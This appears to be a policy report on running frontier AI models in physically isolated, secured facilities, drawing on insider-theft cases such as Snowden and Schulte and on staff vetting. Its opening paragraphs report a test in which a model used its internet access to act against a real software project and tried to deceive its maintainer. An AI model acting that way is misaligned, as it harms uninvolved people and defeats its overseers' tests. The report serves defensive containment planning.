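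The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had acted against a real software project during a test in July and tried to deceive the project's maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. It had switched off the cyber safeguards and left internet access on, so the model misused a connection it had been given and did not break out of a closed environment. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attack did not fall.

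That last result is the best argument for a physical barrier. Developers can train a model to respect the limits of a test, or state the limits in its instructions, but both methods depend on the model's behaviour, which is what is being tested. With no physical connection to the internet, the models could not have reached Hugging Face or the software project, whatever they tried.

Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that by early August the White House was working with AI firms on secret safety measures while lawmakers attacked its approach as "ad-hoc". OpenAI wrote in November that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, a change it made after pausing its most advanced work for more than a week.

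These incidents give only limited support for facility-only use, because both happened during testing and involved no customers. A developer could run its riskiest tests on isolated machines and still serve customers over the internet, as OpenAI does. That would remove much of the danger at far lower cost, but it would not help if a model behaved well in tests and badly in use.

The second limit is that some secured facilities are less isolated than others. A model in a single disconnected building can damage only the machines in that building. A model on a classified network can't reach the public internet, but it may be able to reach hundreds of other secured sites and their files. If it is good at breaking into computers, it could do much more damage there. An isolated building is therefore better for containment, and a model on a shared network should at least be partitioned from everything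 else on it. Even then, people will take code the model writes out of the building and run it elsewhere, along with any flaw the model has planted in it.

### A smaller use: outside evaluators

Far fewer people need to examine a model than want to use it, and a secured room is much easier to justify for the examiners. Developers increasingly ask outside organisations to test their models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. *Take SCIFs* proposed secured rooms for this purpose, because the deep access that good testing may require also makes theft easier.

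*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defence and security institute RUSI, proposes a framework for handling this trade-off. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project and, as a developer, has an interest in how much outsiders get to see. The framework covers private evaluators and independent researchers who study closed models, but not government regulators or open-weight models.

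Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send requests and see the answers, as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. White-box access includes the weights, along with the model's design, training data and development records. Hurel and colleagues divide access into six types, including access to training data and to computing infrastructure, and rate the severity of seven risks for each type. They propose technical, procedural and contractual protections and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible. Several of their principles would be familiar in any SCIF, such as giving people only the access they need, limiting how long they have it, and assuming that an intruder will eventually get in.

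The framework matches protection to access, and most testing would not need a special building, but its seven risks are useful for judging what such a building would add. A sealed room helps most against model theft, because an evaluator can study the weights without holding a copy outside. It also helps against stolen credentials, since a password is of little use to someone who can't get through the door, and against access that lingers after a project ends. Accidental exposure is less likely when nobody can email a file to the wrong person. Capability reconstruction, which means rebuilding a model's abilities from what an evaluator has seen, is harder if the evaluator can't take thousands of the model's answers home.

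Evaluators can bypass a model's safeguards as easily inside a secured facility as outside it, and doing so is often their job. The facility also does little to stop someone with white-box access from tampering with the model, but the developer can limit the damage by giving evaluators a separate copy and destroying it afterwards.

Such a room would be small. Ten evaluators who worked as heavily as the users in the sizing example would need about 1,200 tokens a second, which six chips could supply at the middle speed. The room would need 16 chips just to hold one copy of the model. Evaluators who work before release also test a series of unfinished versions, each a very large file that has to be brought in. The simplest place for the room is therefore on the developer's premises, close to where those versions are made, provided that the evaluators can work there without the developer watching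 them.

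## How secrets have left classified facilities

A guarded room for outside evaluators protects the weights only if the people admitted to it don't carry secrets out. Court papers, audits and internal reviews describe five cases that came to light between 2010 and 2024 in which people with clearances stole US government secrets.

| Person and job | What they took | From first known theft to discovery | How the loss came to light |
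|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning, Army intelligence analyst | More than 700,000 documents | About five months | An online acquaintance told the authorities |
| Edward Snowden, NSA contractor | About 1.5 million documents | About 11 months | Newspapers published some of them |
| Harold Martin, contractor at the NSA and other agencies | Paper files and up to 50 terabytes of data | Nearly 20 years | The FBI searched his home |
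| Joshua Schulte, CIA software developer | Between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, including hacking tools | Nearly 11 months | WikiLeaks announced that it had them |
| Asif Rahman, CIA analyst | Printed documents, some of them Top Secret | About six months | Two of them appeared on social media |

As far as the public record shows, the facility's own monitoring did not raise the alarm in any of these cases.

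### Four people who took documents

Manning worked in a SCIF at an American base in Iraq, on computers connected to SIPRNet, the military's Secret-level network. In early 2010 she copied battlefield reports from Iraq and Afghanistan and about 250,000 State Department cables, carried them out on discs and sent them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. Soldiers in her unit often brought in music discs, so hers attracted no attention.

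The unit had no effective control over removable media, so Manning could carry the files out of the room. She was able to read them because hardly anyone was enforcing need to know. Her job of analysing threats around Baghdad did not require cables from embassies on other continents. The State Department had put the cables on the network after the attacks of September 2001, when agencies were under pressure to share more.

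Snowden had even wider access. He was a systems administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii, so he could open files that ordinary users couldn't. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016) dates the start of his mass copying to July 2012. None of his methods required advanced computer skills. He began with ordinary downloading software that the NSA kept on its classified networks for administrators. Later he used his administrator rights to search colleagues' personal drives, and he persuaded several colleagues to give him their login details. One of them lost a security clearance as a result and resigned.

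In 2012, another administrator noticed that Snowden's network storage was far fuller than most people's and asked him about it. Snowden described a task that fitted his job and went on copying. The colleague is hard to blame, because administrators move large numbers of files for good reasons and a busy office can't investigate every full drive.

The committee's review is hostile to Snowden, and its staff did not directly interview him or his co-workers. Its figure of 1.5 million is the number of documents removed, and Snowden says he has never given anyone all of them. Both he and Manning said they acted to expose wrongdoing, and after Snowden's disclosures Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. But for someone designing a secured facility, their motives matter less than how few obstacles they met.

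Motherboard reported that when Snowden left, the NSA had no reliable list of its privileged users (administrators and others with unusually broad access) or of the people allowed to move data on removable media. The agency responded to his leaks with 40 security measures. In an audit dated 29 August 2016, the Department of Defense Inspector General examined seven of the measures most relevant to insiders. The NSA had carried out four of them at least in part. For example, it had drawn up a new system of access levels for administrators and had begun to require two people to be present in its data centres. But it had not reduced the number of privileged users or of people authorised to transfer data, and it was not fully monitoring what privileged users did. The auditors also found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

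FBI agents had searched Martin's home in Maryland two days before the date on that audit. Martin had worked for at least seven private contractors since 1993, on assignments across the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. His plea agreement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Harold T. Martin, III* (2019), records that he began taking classified papers and files home in the late 1990s. He kept them in his home and car, although he had been specifically warned in training not to. The agreement describes 20 of the documents, which came from the NSA, the CIA, the military's Cyber Command and the agency that runs spy satellites. One, about Cyber Command's capabilities and operations, was dated 17 August 2016. Martin must have taken it in the ten days before the search, more than three years after Snowden's disclosures had supposedly alerted every agency to the danger.

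Martin took as much as 50 terabytes of data in total, according to CyberScoop, but he does not seem to have been a spy. DW's *Ex-NSA contractor jailed over stolen data* (2019) reported that the judge saw no evidence that he had intended to pass anything on. He was a hoarder who for two decades broke the simplest rule of a classified facility, that the material stays inside. The facts he admitted don't explain how he got so much of it out. His house and car lacked the protections of a SCIF, so anyone who broke into them could have taken the material.

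The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA analyst pleads guilty to transmitting Top Secret National Defense Information* describes how the analyst, Rahman, printed classified documents at work from the spring of 2024 and took them home, much as the airman Jack Teixeira had done before his arrest in 2023. On 17 October Rahman printed two Top Secret documents about an American ally's planned actions against an adversary, photographed them and sent them to people who had no right to see them. The documents were on social media the next day. A grand jury indicted him three weeks later, and a judge eventually sentenced him to three years and one month, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA analyst sentenced to over three years in prison*.

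Three weeks is fast, which suggests that investigators could find out who had opened and printed the two documents. The CIA's records were evidently good enough to trace a leak once it was public. But Rahman had been removing papers for about six months by then, and nobody had stopped him at the printer or at the door. If he had quietly given them to a foreign government, there might have been no investigation.

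### The CIA's stolen hacking tools

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of hacking tools, which it called Vault 7, from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, the part of the agency that breaks into foreign computers. Among the public cases, Vault 7 is the closest precedent for the escape of dangerous AI outputs. A stolen hacking tool can do harm through what it reveals, as a stolen document can, but whoever holds the tool may also be able to use it. The same would be true of a working attack written by an AI model.

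The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* gives the prosecution's account, which a jury accepted in 2022. Schulte had been a developer at the center since 2012, and for a time also administered one of the servers on which he and his colleagues built their tools. After he fell out with another developer, managers moved him to a different branch in March 2016. The following month he used his administrator powers to give himself control of a project he had been taken off. Managers noticed, warned him, and ordered developers to hand over their administrator rights to another division.

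The controls had worked up to this point, but Schulte had secretly kept an administrator session open. On the evening of 20 April, after his colleagues had left, he used it to restore his rights, copied the whole archive of tools from the backups and deleted hundreds of log files. He then sent the archive to WikiLeaks from his home computer. His 40-year sentence also covers other crimes, including possession of child sexual abuse material.

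Prosecutors said the theft cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars and endangered its staff and operations. WikiLeaks published material from the archive 26 times between March and November 2017.

The CIA's own inquiry criticized the agency more harshly than the prosecutors did. The *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), which a US senator later released with many passages blacked out, calls the theft the largest data loss in CIA history. It estimates that between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes were stolen. The investigators could not narrow the range because the developers' network, DevLAN, kept no adequate record of what its users did.

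Day-to-day security at the center had become "woefully lax". Users shared administrator passwords, and the center had no effective control over removable media. It had not put most of its sensitive tools in separate compartments, so need-to-know limits barely applied to them. Users could also access old data indefinitely, so a thief could take years of work in one evening.

DevLAN had nevertheless been certified and accredited, and the task force accepted that it met every agency requirement at the time. None of the failures the task force listed at the center involved the building. An AI facility could pass inspection with all the same weaknesses, particularly if the inspectors concentrated on walls, locks and alarms.

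The agency's main office network was much better protected, and the task force called the CIA an early leader in that work. DevLAN was a "mission system", the agency's term for a system that a unit runs for its own purposes. The CIA had been slow to extend monitoring to mission systems that were not connected to the main network, partly because of cost and partly because their owners resisted. Disconnecting a system from other networks makes it harder for outsiders to reach, but here it had also left the system outside the agency's monitoring. A disconnected AI facility would run the same risk, and would need its own monitoring specialists and software because those used for the developer's ordinary network could not monitor it from outside.

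The CIA did not know about the theft until WikiLeaks announced it. The task force wrote that if a foreign state had taken the tools and said nothing, the agency might still have been unaware of the loss in October 2017. It added that the same would be true of the theft of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems.

One part of the archive, a separate folder called Gold that held the finished versions of the tools, may have escaped the theft. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have it. One sign it cited was that WikiLeaks had published older material from another part of the network even though Gold held newer and easier versions. That is reasonable evidence but not proof, as WikiLeaks might have had its own reasons for holding them back. Gold was better protected than the rest of the archive, and its size of several terabytes made it harder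 to take out. Model weights are also harder to steal because of their size, but a single exploit is too small to benefit in this way.

The task force recommended much stricter handling of hacking tools and zero-day exploits. It wanted the CIA to use physical barriers as well as software to separate the tools, and the people and knowledge behind them. An AI facility would at least need to prevent users from reading one another's sessions, and regularly delete old answers or lock them away. Otherwise, a model that looks for flaws every day will build up an archive much like the CIA's.

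The center had also not prepared to limit the damage if its tools became public. Limiting such damage is easier for defenders than for spies. An intelligence agency keeps flaws secret so that it can keep using them, and the collection that could be stolen grows every month. A facility that used a model to protect software could report each flaw to the software's maker as soon as it was confirmed. Most of the flaws in a stolen archive would then have already been fixed.

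But fixes take time to reach users. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the NSA. How it got them has never become public. In March 2017, Microsoft issued a fix for the most dangerous of the flaws the tools exploited. Two months later, enough computers still lacked the fix that the WannaCry worm, which used one of the tools to spread, disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

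A more recent theft took place inside a private company, which makes it closer in some ways to what an AI developer might face. Peter Williams was a general manager at an American contractor that sold hacking software to the United States and its allies. He stole at least eight components of such software from the company's secure network between April 2022 and August 2025 and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He received $1.3 million, and the thefts cost his employer $35 million. The Department of Justice adds that he kept dealing with the broker after the FBI had interviewed him about the thefts.

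Williams took much less than Snowden or Schulte. He took eight components over more than three years, too little to set off an alarm for unusually large transfers. His seniority probably helped too, since few people question a general manager's reasons for looking at the company's products. A facility that monitors for bulk copying would have a fair chance of catching another Snowden, but very little chance of catching someone who takes only a few files.

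### Malicious software on disconnected systems

Outsiders have also got into systems that had no connection to the internet, though much less about this is public. In 2008 a malicious program spread through the US military's networks, including classified ones. In 2010 William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, disclosed that it had started when someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East. He blamed a foreign intelligence agency. The program was designed to collect information and send it back, but officials have not published evidence that any secrets got out that way.

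The rule that failed required storage media to be checked before they entered a classified system. The Pentagon banned flash drives in November 2008 and spent more than a year cleaning its networks. Manning was carrying discs out of a base in Iraq at about the time the cleaning ended.

The infection could spread so widely because the classified networks connected many sites. A single isolated building would have limited the damage but might not have kept the program out. The computers that controlled centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, for example, had no internet connection, but a worm called Stuxnet still reached them, most likely on removable drives or contractors' equipment. It made the centrifuges run at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. Security researchers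 identified the worm in 2010, at least a year after it became active. Press accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it.

Stealing from a disconnected system requires a way in and a way out, while sabotage requires only a way in. Tampering is therefore the more likely threat to an AI facility. Someone could alter the model or the software around it by hiding something in an update that staff have to bring inside. The air gap still helps a great deal, because such an attack requires patience, good intelligence about the target and usually somebody's unwitting help. Only a few states have shown they can do it, whereas none of the five insiders in the table needed a government's backing.

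### How often insiders steal secrets

These cases are notorious, so they are weak evidence of how common such thefts are. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many people stole secrets and how many had the chance to.

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study from a Defense Department research centre, provides the best public count of offenders. It covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related crimes in those years, of whom 138 are known to have held a clearance when they began.

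The number of people with clearances is less certain. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted about 5.1 million in October 2013 and 4.2 million two years later. Figures for earlier decades are incomplete, so the estimates below use a range of three to five million throughout. This range is least reliable for the first period.

| When the spying began | Offenders known to have held clearances | Average per year | Per million cleared people per year |
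|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 51 | 1.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 1980–1989 | 50 | 5.0 | 1.0 to 1.7 |
| 1990–2015 | 37 | 1.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

On the most recent figures, about one in every 2 to 3.5 million cleared people begins spying in a given year and is later caught. At that rate, a facility with 1,000 users would average one such case every 2,000 to 3,500 years.

That number is a poor basis for planning, mainly because it leaves out everyone who was never caught, and some of those who were caught had spied for many years. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, spied for Cuba for three decades with his wife, Gwendolyn. He mostly memorised what he read or took notes, which she typed up at home, so a search for discs and drives would have found nothing. Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba, reported to the Cubans for 17 years. Someone equally careful who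 started in 2010 might still be spying today. The count for 1990–2015 is therefore bound to rise, and the table does not show that spying has fallen by two-thirds since the 1980s.

The government also keeps some cases quiet. In 2004 prosecutors indicted Marta Rita Velazquez, who had recruited Montes, but they did not unseal the indictment until 2013. Herbig, who worked from published sources, says there are undoubtedly more cases that the public hasn't heard about and others that nobody has uncovered.

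The definition of the offence has changed too. An article in the CIA's journal explains that a 2003 essay on the psychology of spying left out leaking because it was not then a leading threat. Prosecutors have since treated many more leaks as espionage. About 95 per cent of offenders in Herbig's first two groups had committed what the study calls classic espionage, passing secrets to a foreign government, but the share fell to 78 per cent after 1990. The study might not count some very damaging thefts. It looks for people who passed secrets on or meant to, which may exclude a hoarder like Martin. It covers only Americans, and Williams is Australian. He was charged with theft of trade secrets, and his lawyers said the tools he sold were not classified, according to ClearanceJobs' *U.S. Defense Contractor Faces 87 Months in Prison for Selling Secrets* (2026).

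Failed attempts inflate the count, since about a quarter of the offenders who began after 1990 were caught before they had passed anything on.

A bigger problem with applying the general rate to an AI facility is that most people with clearances have access to little worth stealing. Of the 4.2 million who held them in 2015, more than a million had no access to classified information at the time, and many others would have seen only routine Secret material. But everyone in an AI facility would be using the AI it was built to protect. The NSA may be a better comparison. It doesn't publish its staff size, but outside estimates go up to about 40,000. In the ten years to 2016, investigators discovered two mass thefts there, Snowden's and Martin's. With 40,000 staff, that is about five per million people a year, at least ten times the general rate. This figure is rough, and it is biased because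 the NSA is an obvious choice only in light of those two thefts.

At the NSA's rate, a facility with 1,000 users would have one discovered mass theft every 200 years. If investigators find only one thief in ten, a mass theft would actually happen every 20 years. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and there is no good way to check it.

Even that pessimistic figure is better than many people would expect after reading about Snowden and Schulte. Millions of people hold clearances in any given year, and nearly all of them, so far as anyone knows, have kept the secrets they were trusted with. A facility that chose its users as carefully as the intelligence agencies do, and kept their number small, could reasonably hope to go for years without a serious theft. Most AI developers don't vet their staff to that standard, so they can't assume the government's rate would apply to them.

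The losses vary widely in size. Many of the people in Herbig's study passed on a few documents, or none, while Snowden took 1.5 million and Schulte took everything his unit had built. Even if thefts are rare, a single one can include the entire archive. Snowden, Schulte and Manning could all access far more than their work required. Keeping the group small makes a theft less likely but does not limit its size, which depends on how much each user can open, copy and carry out before anyone notices.

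## Vetting and watching the people inside

Government agencies try to prevent insider theft by vetting people and then monitoring them. In 2011, after Manning's leaks, President Obama ordered US agencies that run classified computer networks to set up insider-threat programmes. A full programme combines background investigations, continuous checks, monitoring of computer activity, two-person rules and division of knowledge. The evidence for all of these is patchy because no agency will admit a random group of unvetted people for comparison. Researchers mostly have to study known failures instead.

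### What each measure does

Applicants for a clearance fill in a long form about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Lying on the form is a federal crime. Investigators compare the answers with official records and, for the higher clearances, interview the applicants and people who know them.

This process examines a person's past, and people can change. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, collected failures from many industries for managers of nuclear sites. They found that many insiders who stole from guarded facilities gave no sign of dishonesty until long after they were hired. Leonid Smirnov, who took 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, was a trusted employee of many years. Investigations probably do more good than such cases suggest, because the people they screen out never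 get the chance to steal and so don't appear in case studies.

The US government used to repeat background investigations every five or ten years, depending on the clearance. It now relies mainly on automated checks of criminal, financial and other records, which can reveal an arrest or a large unexplained payment within days. They are most useful against people who steal for money. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed his lie-detector tests while living far beyond his salary. Someone who leaks out of vanity or conviction may have ordinary finances.

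Monitoring software records what each user opens, searches for, prints and copies, and alerts an analyst to anything unusual. As in Rahman's case, it is better at reconstructing a theft than at preventing one, partly because insiders learn how it works. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him. Bunn and Sagan also describe a Russian institute with two radiation detectors outside a vault of weapons-grade material. The staff switched off the more sensitive one every Thursday because work in the building next door kept setting it off, so an insider could have planned a theft for that day.

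Colleagues can notice things that software can't. *Seven science-based commandments for understanding and countering insider threats* draws on 35 years of research, much of it from a Defense Department personnel-security centre, and argues for paying more attention to human behaviour and relying less on technology alone. A study of computer sabotage cited by Bunn and Sagan found that 97 per cent of the saboteurs had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand, and that their organisations had ignored the signs. This doesn't show that colleagues could reliably identify saboteurs, because the researchers began with known cases and didn't measure how many harmless employees also worry the people around them, as quite a few do in most offices.

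Under a two-person rule, nobody can do something sensitive alone. If one person in 2,000 would steal and a manager pairs people at random, the chance that both members of a pair would steal is one in four million. But real thieves choose their partners, and in one database that Bunn and Sagan use, about 10 per cent of the crimes were conspiracies of several insiders. Guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites, so a guard isn't always a safe choice for the second person. Honest people can also give way to threats. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together, by taking the families of two managers hostage. (Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.) Even so, the rule forces a would-be thief either to recruit a colleague,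 who may report the approach, or to commit a second serious crime.

Dividing up knowledge limits how much any one person can steal. The best evidence is that the CIA lost an entire archive of hacking tools partly because it had not separated them. But it can also prevent anyone from seeing the whole of a colleague's behaviour. In 2009 Major Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. He had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years, and the FBI had seen his emails to a foreign terrorist. Two offices of an FBI-led task force each wrongly believed that the other was following those emails. Each base destroyed its detailed personnel files on him when he moved on, and the evaluations that followed him were all positive.

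### Jack Teixeira and the colleagues who noticed

The Air National Guard had most of these measures in place when Jack Teixeira began leaking. Teixeira was a junior airman who helped maintain computer systems for an intelligence unit at Otis Air National Guard Base in Massachusetts. He had a Top Secret clearance and access to JWICS, the Top Secret network, although his job did not require him to read intelligence. From 2022 he shared classified material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with small groups on Discord, a chat service. He typed out some of it and later posted photographs of documents. The posts spread to the wider internet, and the FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence.

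Well before that, in September 2022, a colleague saw him making notes from classified intelligence, and his superiors told him to stop. The next month he asked such detailed questions at an intelligence briefing that they ordered him to stop his "deep dives" into the subject, but they also offered him a chance to retrain for an intelligence job. At the end of January 2023 a sergeant saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his work. Each time, the unit treated the problem as a disciplinary matter, and he kept his access.

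CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed* reported that the Air Force inspector general counted at least four security incidents after which members of Teixeira's unit failed to act properly. His supervisors did not know that he was posting secrets online. Three people in the supervisory chain knew about some of the incidents, and a smaller number of colleagues had a fuller picture but deliberately withheld the full details from security officials for fear that the officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that if any of them had come forward, the officials would probably have restricted his access and ended the leak several months earlier.

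In the inspector general's view, Teixeira alone was responsible for the leaks, but his unit had made them easier. The US Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit* announced the inquiry, which was separate from the criminal case and also examined organisations outside the unit. Night crews of about three people worked with little supervision, and one person was sometimes alone in a room full of classified material. Nobody checked what anyone printed. Leaders had encouraged support staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. This was a reasonable way to raise morale, but it taught Teixeira, a computer technician, that reading intelligence was part of his job.

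The Air National Guard took action against 15 people for dereliction of duty. Punishing them may make others more willing to report, but someone who is slightly worried about a friend will still hesitate if the only choices are to say nothing or to risk ending the friend's career. A facility could offer a milder first step, such as having an analyst quietly review the friend's computer records before any suspension. In Teixeira's case, those records would have shown that he was reading far more than a technician needed.

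### Bruce Ivins and the trusted expert

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. The letters infected at least 22 people and killed five. They praised Allah and called for America's death, but the Justice Department eventually concluded that they came from Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the US Army's main laboratory for defence against infectious diseases.

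Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case against him. Some of his colleagues never accepted it, and a National Academy of Sciences panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. Bunn and Sagan treat him as the most likely culprit based on the best available evidence.

If they are right, he was not a terrorist in the usual sense. He had no sympathy for al-Qaeda and had done important work on a controversial anthrax vaccine. His main motive seems to have been to renew national interest in the threat, though he also stood to gain money and status. Bunn and Sagan think he probably did not mean to kill anyone, since he could have caused far more deaths. An investigation that looked for disloyalty or foreign contacts would have found nothing.

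A different kind of check might have stopped him. Experts who later studied his psychiatric records with a court's permission concluded that his history should have disqualified him from his clearance. A two-person rule would have prevented him from working alone in the laboratory late at night, as he did in the weeks around the mailings. He remained trusted enough to help the FBI with its early analysis of the spores.

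An AI facility would depend on people like him. Often only one specialist in the room would understand a dangerous output well enough to recognise it, and managers would be reluctant to question or replace them. Some specialists might also believe that the public underestimates the danger. One of them could release a working attack to prove the point, expecting it to do little harm.

### Calculation: the chance of admitting a thief

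The number of people a facility can admit before it should expect a thief among them depends on how likely each person is to steal. Suppose that one person in 2,000 would steal something important at some point while working there. This rate is an assumption, but it matches the pessimistic estimate for the NSA over a ten-year career, which assumes that investigators find only one thief in ten.

If each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's, the chance that all *n* of them are honest is (1,999/2,000) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one thief is whatever remains:

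1 − (1,999/2,000)ⁿ

With 100 people, the chance of at least one thief is about 5 per cent. With 1,000 it is 39 per cent, and with 10,000 it is more than 99 per cent, with five thieves on average. Admitting 100 people rather than 10,000 would change the odds more than any realistic improvement in building design.

The formula leaves out the behaviour of foreign intelligence services. A service that wants something from a facility with 100 users can study all 100 and approach whoever has the worst debts or a family it can threaten. A small group with very valuable access may therefore face a higher risk per person. This weakens the case for keeping the group small but doesn't overturn it, because the facility can also study 100 people far more closely than 10,000.

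### Calculation: the alarms that a good screen produces

Suppose the facility has a remarkably good screening method that catches 90 per cent of thieves and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of honest people. If five of the 10,000 people screened are thieves, it will catch four or five of them, but it will also flag about 200 of the 9,995 honest people. Only about one in 45 of the people flagged will therefore be a thief.

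| People admitted | Chance of at least one thief, without the screen | Honest people flagged | Chance that the screen misses at least one thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 2 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 20 | 5% |
| 10,000 | more than 99% | 200 | 39% |

The screen is still well worth having, as long as somebody investigates the people it flags. If it flags two people out of 100, an experienced investigator could spend weeks on each. Investigating 200 would occupy a whole department, and a monthly screen that flagged different people each time would produce 2,400 cases a year.

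Overworked staff start to ignore alarms. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters set off several sensors as they got through four fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which stores enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. Bunn and Sagan explain that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and that the cameras for checking them had been broken for months. The guards had apparently grown tired of checking the alarms. When they heard the protesters hammering on the wall before dawn, they assumed it was construction work.

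Real screens are also worse than this one. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical lie-detector test of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag almost 1,600 honest people.

In the table, admitting 1,000 people without the screen carries the same 39 per cent risk as admitting 10,000 with it. Cutting the number admitted by nine-tenths therefore reduces the risk as much as a screen that catches nine thieves in ten, without accusing anyone. Doing both would reduce the risk to about 5 per cent. But the cut would shut out 9,000 people, many of whom may have good reasons to use the model.

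### Insiders at AI companies

AI companies have already had insider cases, though the public ones concern technical secrets and business plans rather than model weights. The best documented is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced in March 2024 that a grand jury had indicted him on four counts of trade secret theft. He had moved confidential files from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working for two technology companies in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of both economic espionage and trade secret theft.

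According to the original indictment, Ding uploaded more than 500 files over about a year, many of them about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. To get past the company's monitoring, he copied text into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office to make it look as if he was at work. He could not have uploaded the files from a computer with no outside connection, and the badge trick would have been much harder at a door where a guard recognised each person.

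*Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, an announcement by the US Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes a more recent case in which three engineers are charged with conspiring to steal secrets from Google and other companies and transferring confidential data to places including Iran. If prosecutors prove the conspiracy, the case will be another reason to plan for groups of thieves as well as those who act alone.

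In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recording device. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives the government's account. Around 30 September, OpenAI staff found the device, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room. The company determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Cameras had recorded the engineer near the room on several dates, though he was not authorized to enter it. He had worked at the company since July 2025.

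The former OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room pleaded not guilty in November to the single charge, which carries up to five years in prison (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026). Prosecutors say he was planning to fly to Saudi Arabia (ABC News, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, 2026). His lawyer calls the allegations out of character and says his one-way ticket was prepaid (Forlini, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, 2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights (TechSpot, *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room*, 2026).

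Whoever planted the device, it was in place for only about two days, which is a good result by the standards of classified facilities. But it was in a room where executives discussed unreleased research and dealings with the government, and securing the weights would not have protected those conversations.

### Five tiers of staff

The *Security Architecture Overview* for the SL5 Standard, a set of rules for reaching RAND's highest grade of protection, proposes a vetting system for AI developers' staff. It divides them into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how much access they have to protected models and critical infrastructure.

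At SenL-1, an employee goes through baseline checks, signs an ordinary nondisclosure agreement and faces periodic monitoring. At the two highest levels, investigators interview the employee and the people who vouch for them, and verify what they say. Anyone who works with the most strictly separated systems faces intensive monitoring. The most trusted employees must also follow rules specific to what they look after and accept restrictions that apply after they leave. Two people must approve critical operations on a protected model.

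Red Zones are the areas where staff may store or process protected information, and they contain every terminal connected to the protected network. Only someone at SenL-5, the most demanding level of vetting, may enter one without an escort, and even then the two-person rule applies. If a developer let outside customers work in a Red Zone, each customer would need either SenL-5 vetting or an escort. A facility with 50 desks would struggle to find 50 escorts, so in practice it would have to vet its customers as thoroughly as its most trusted engineers.

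Matching the effort to the risk is sensible, since a developer can't interview every salesperson's neighbours, but nobody has yet shown how well the proposal works. The *Security Architecture Overview* describes the tiers as the closest feasible private equivalent of a government clearance. It acknowledges that developers may need government help to reach the protection they want, possibly through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws.

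### What a private employer may not do

American employment law explains much of that gap. Since 1988 it has barred most private employers from requiring or even requesting lie-detector tests, which the CIA and NSA use routinely. The tests might not help companies much anyway, because many honest people fail them.

Companies' lack of access to government records matters more. A government investigator can consult criminal, immigration and intelligence files that no company can see. A company usually buys a report from a background-checking firm. It needs the applicant's written consent to do this, and it must show the applicant the report before rejecting them because of it. A company almost certainly won't know that a foreign intelligence service has recruited an applicant, though the FBI might.

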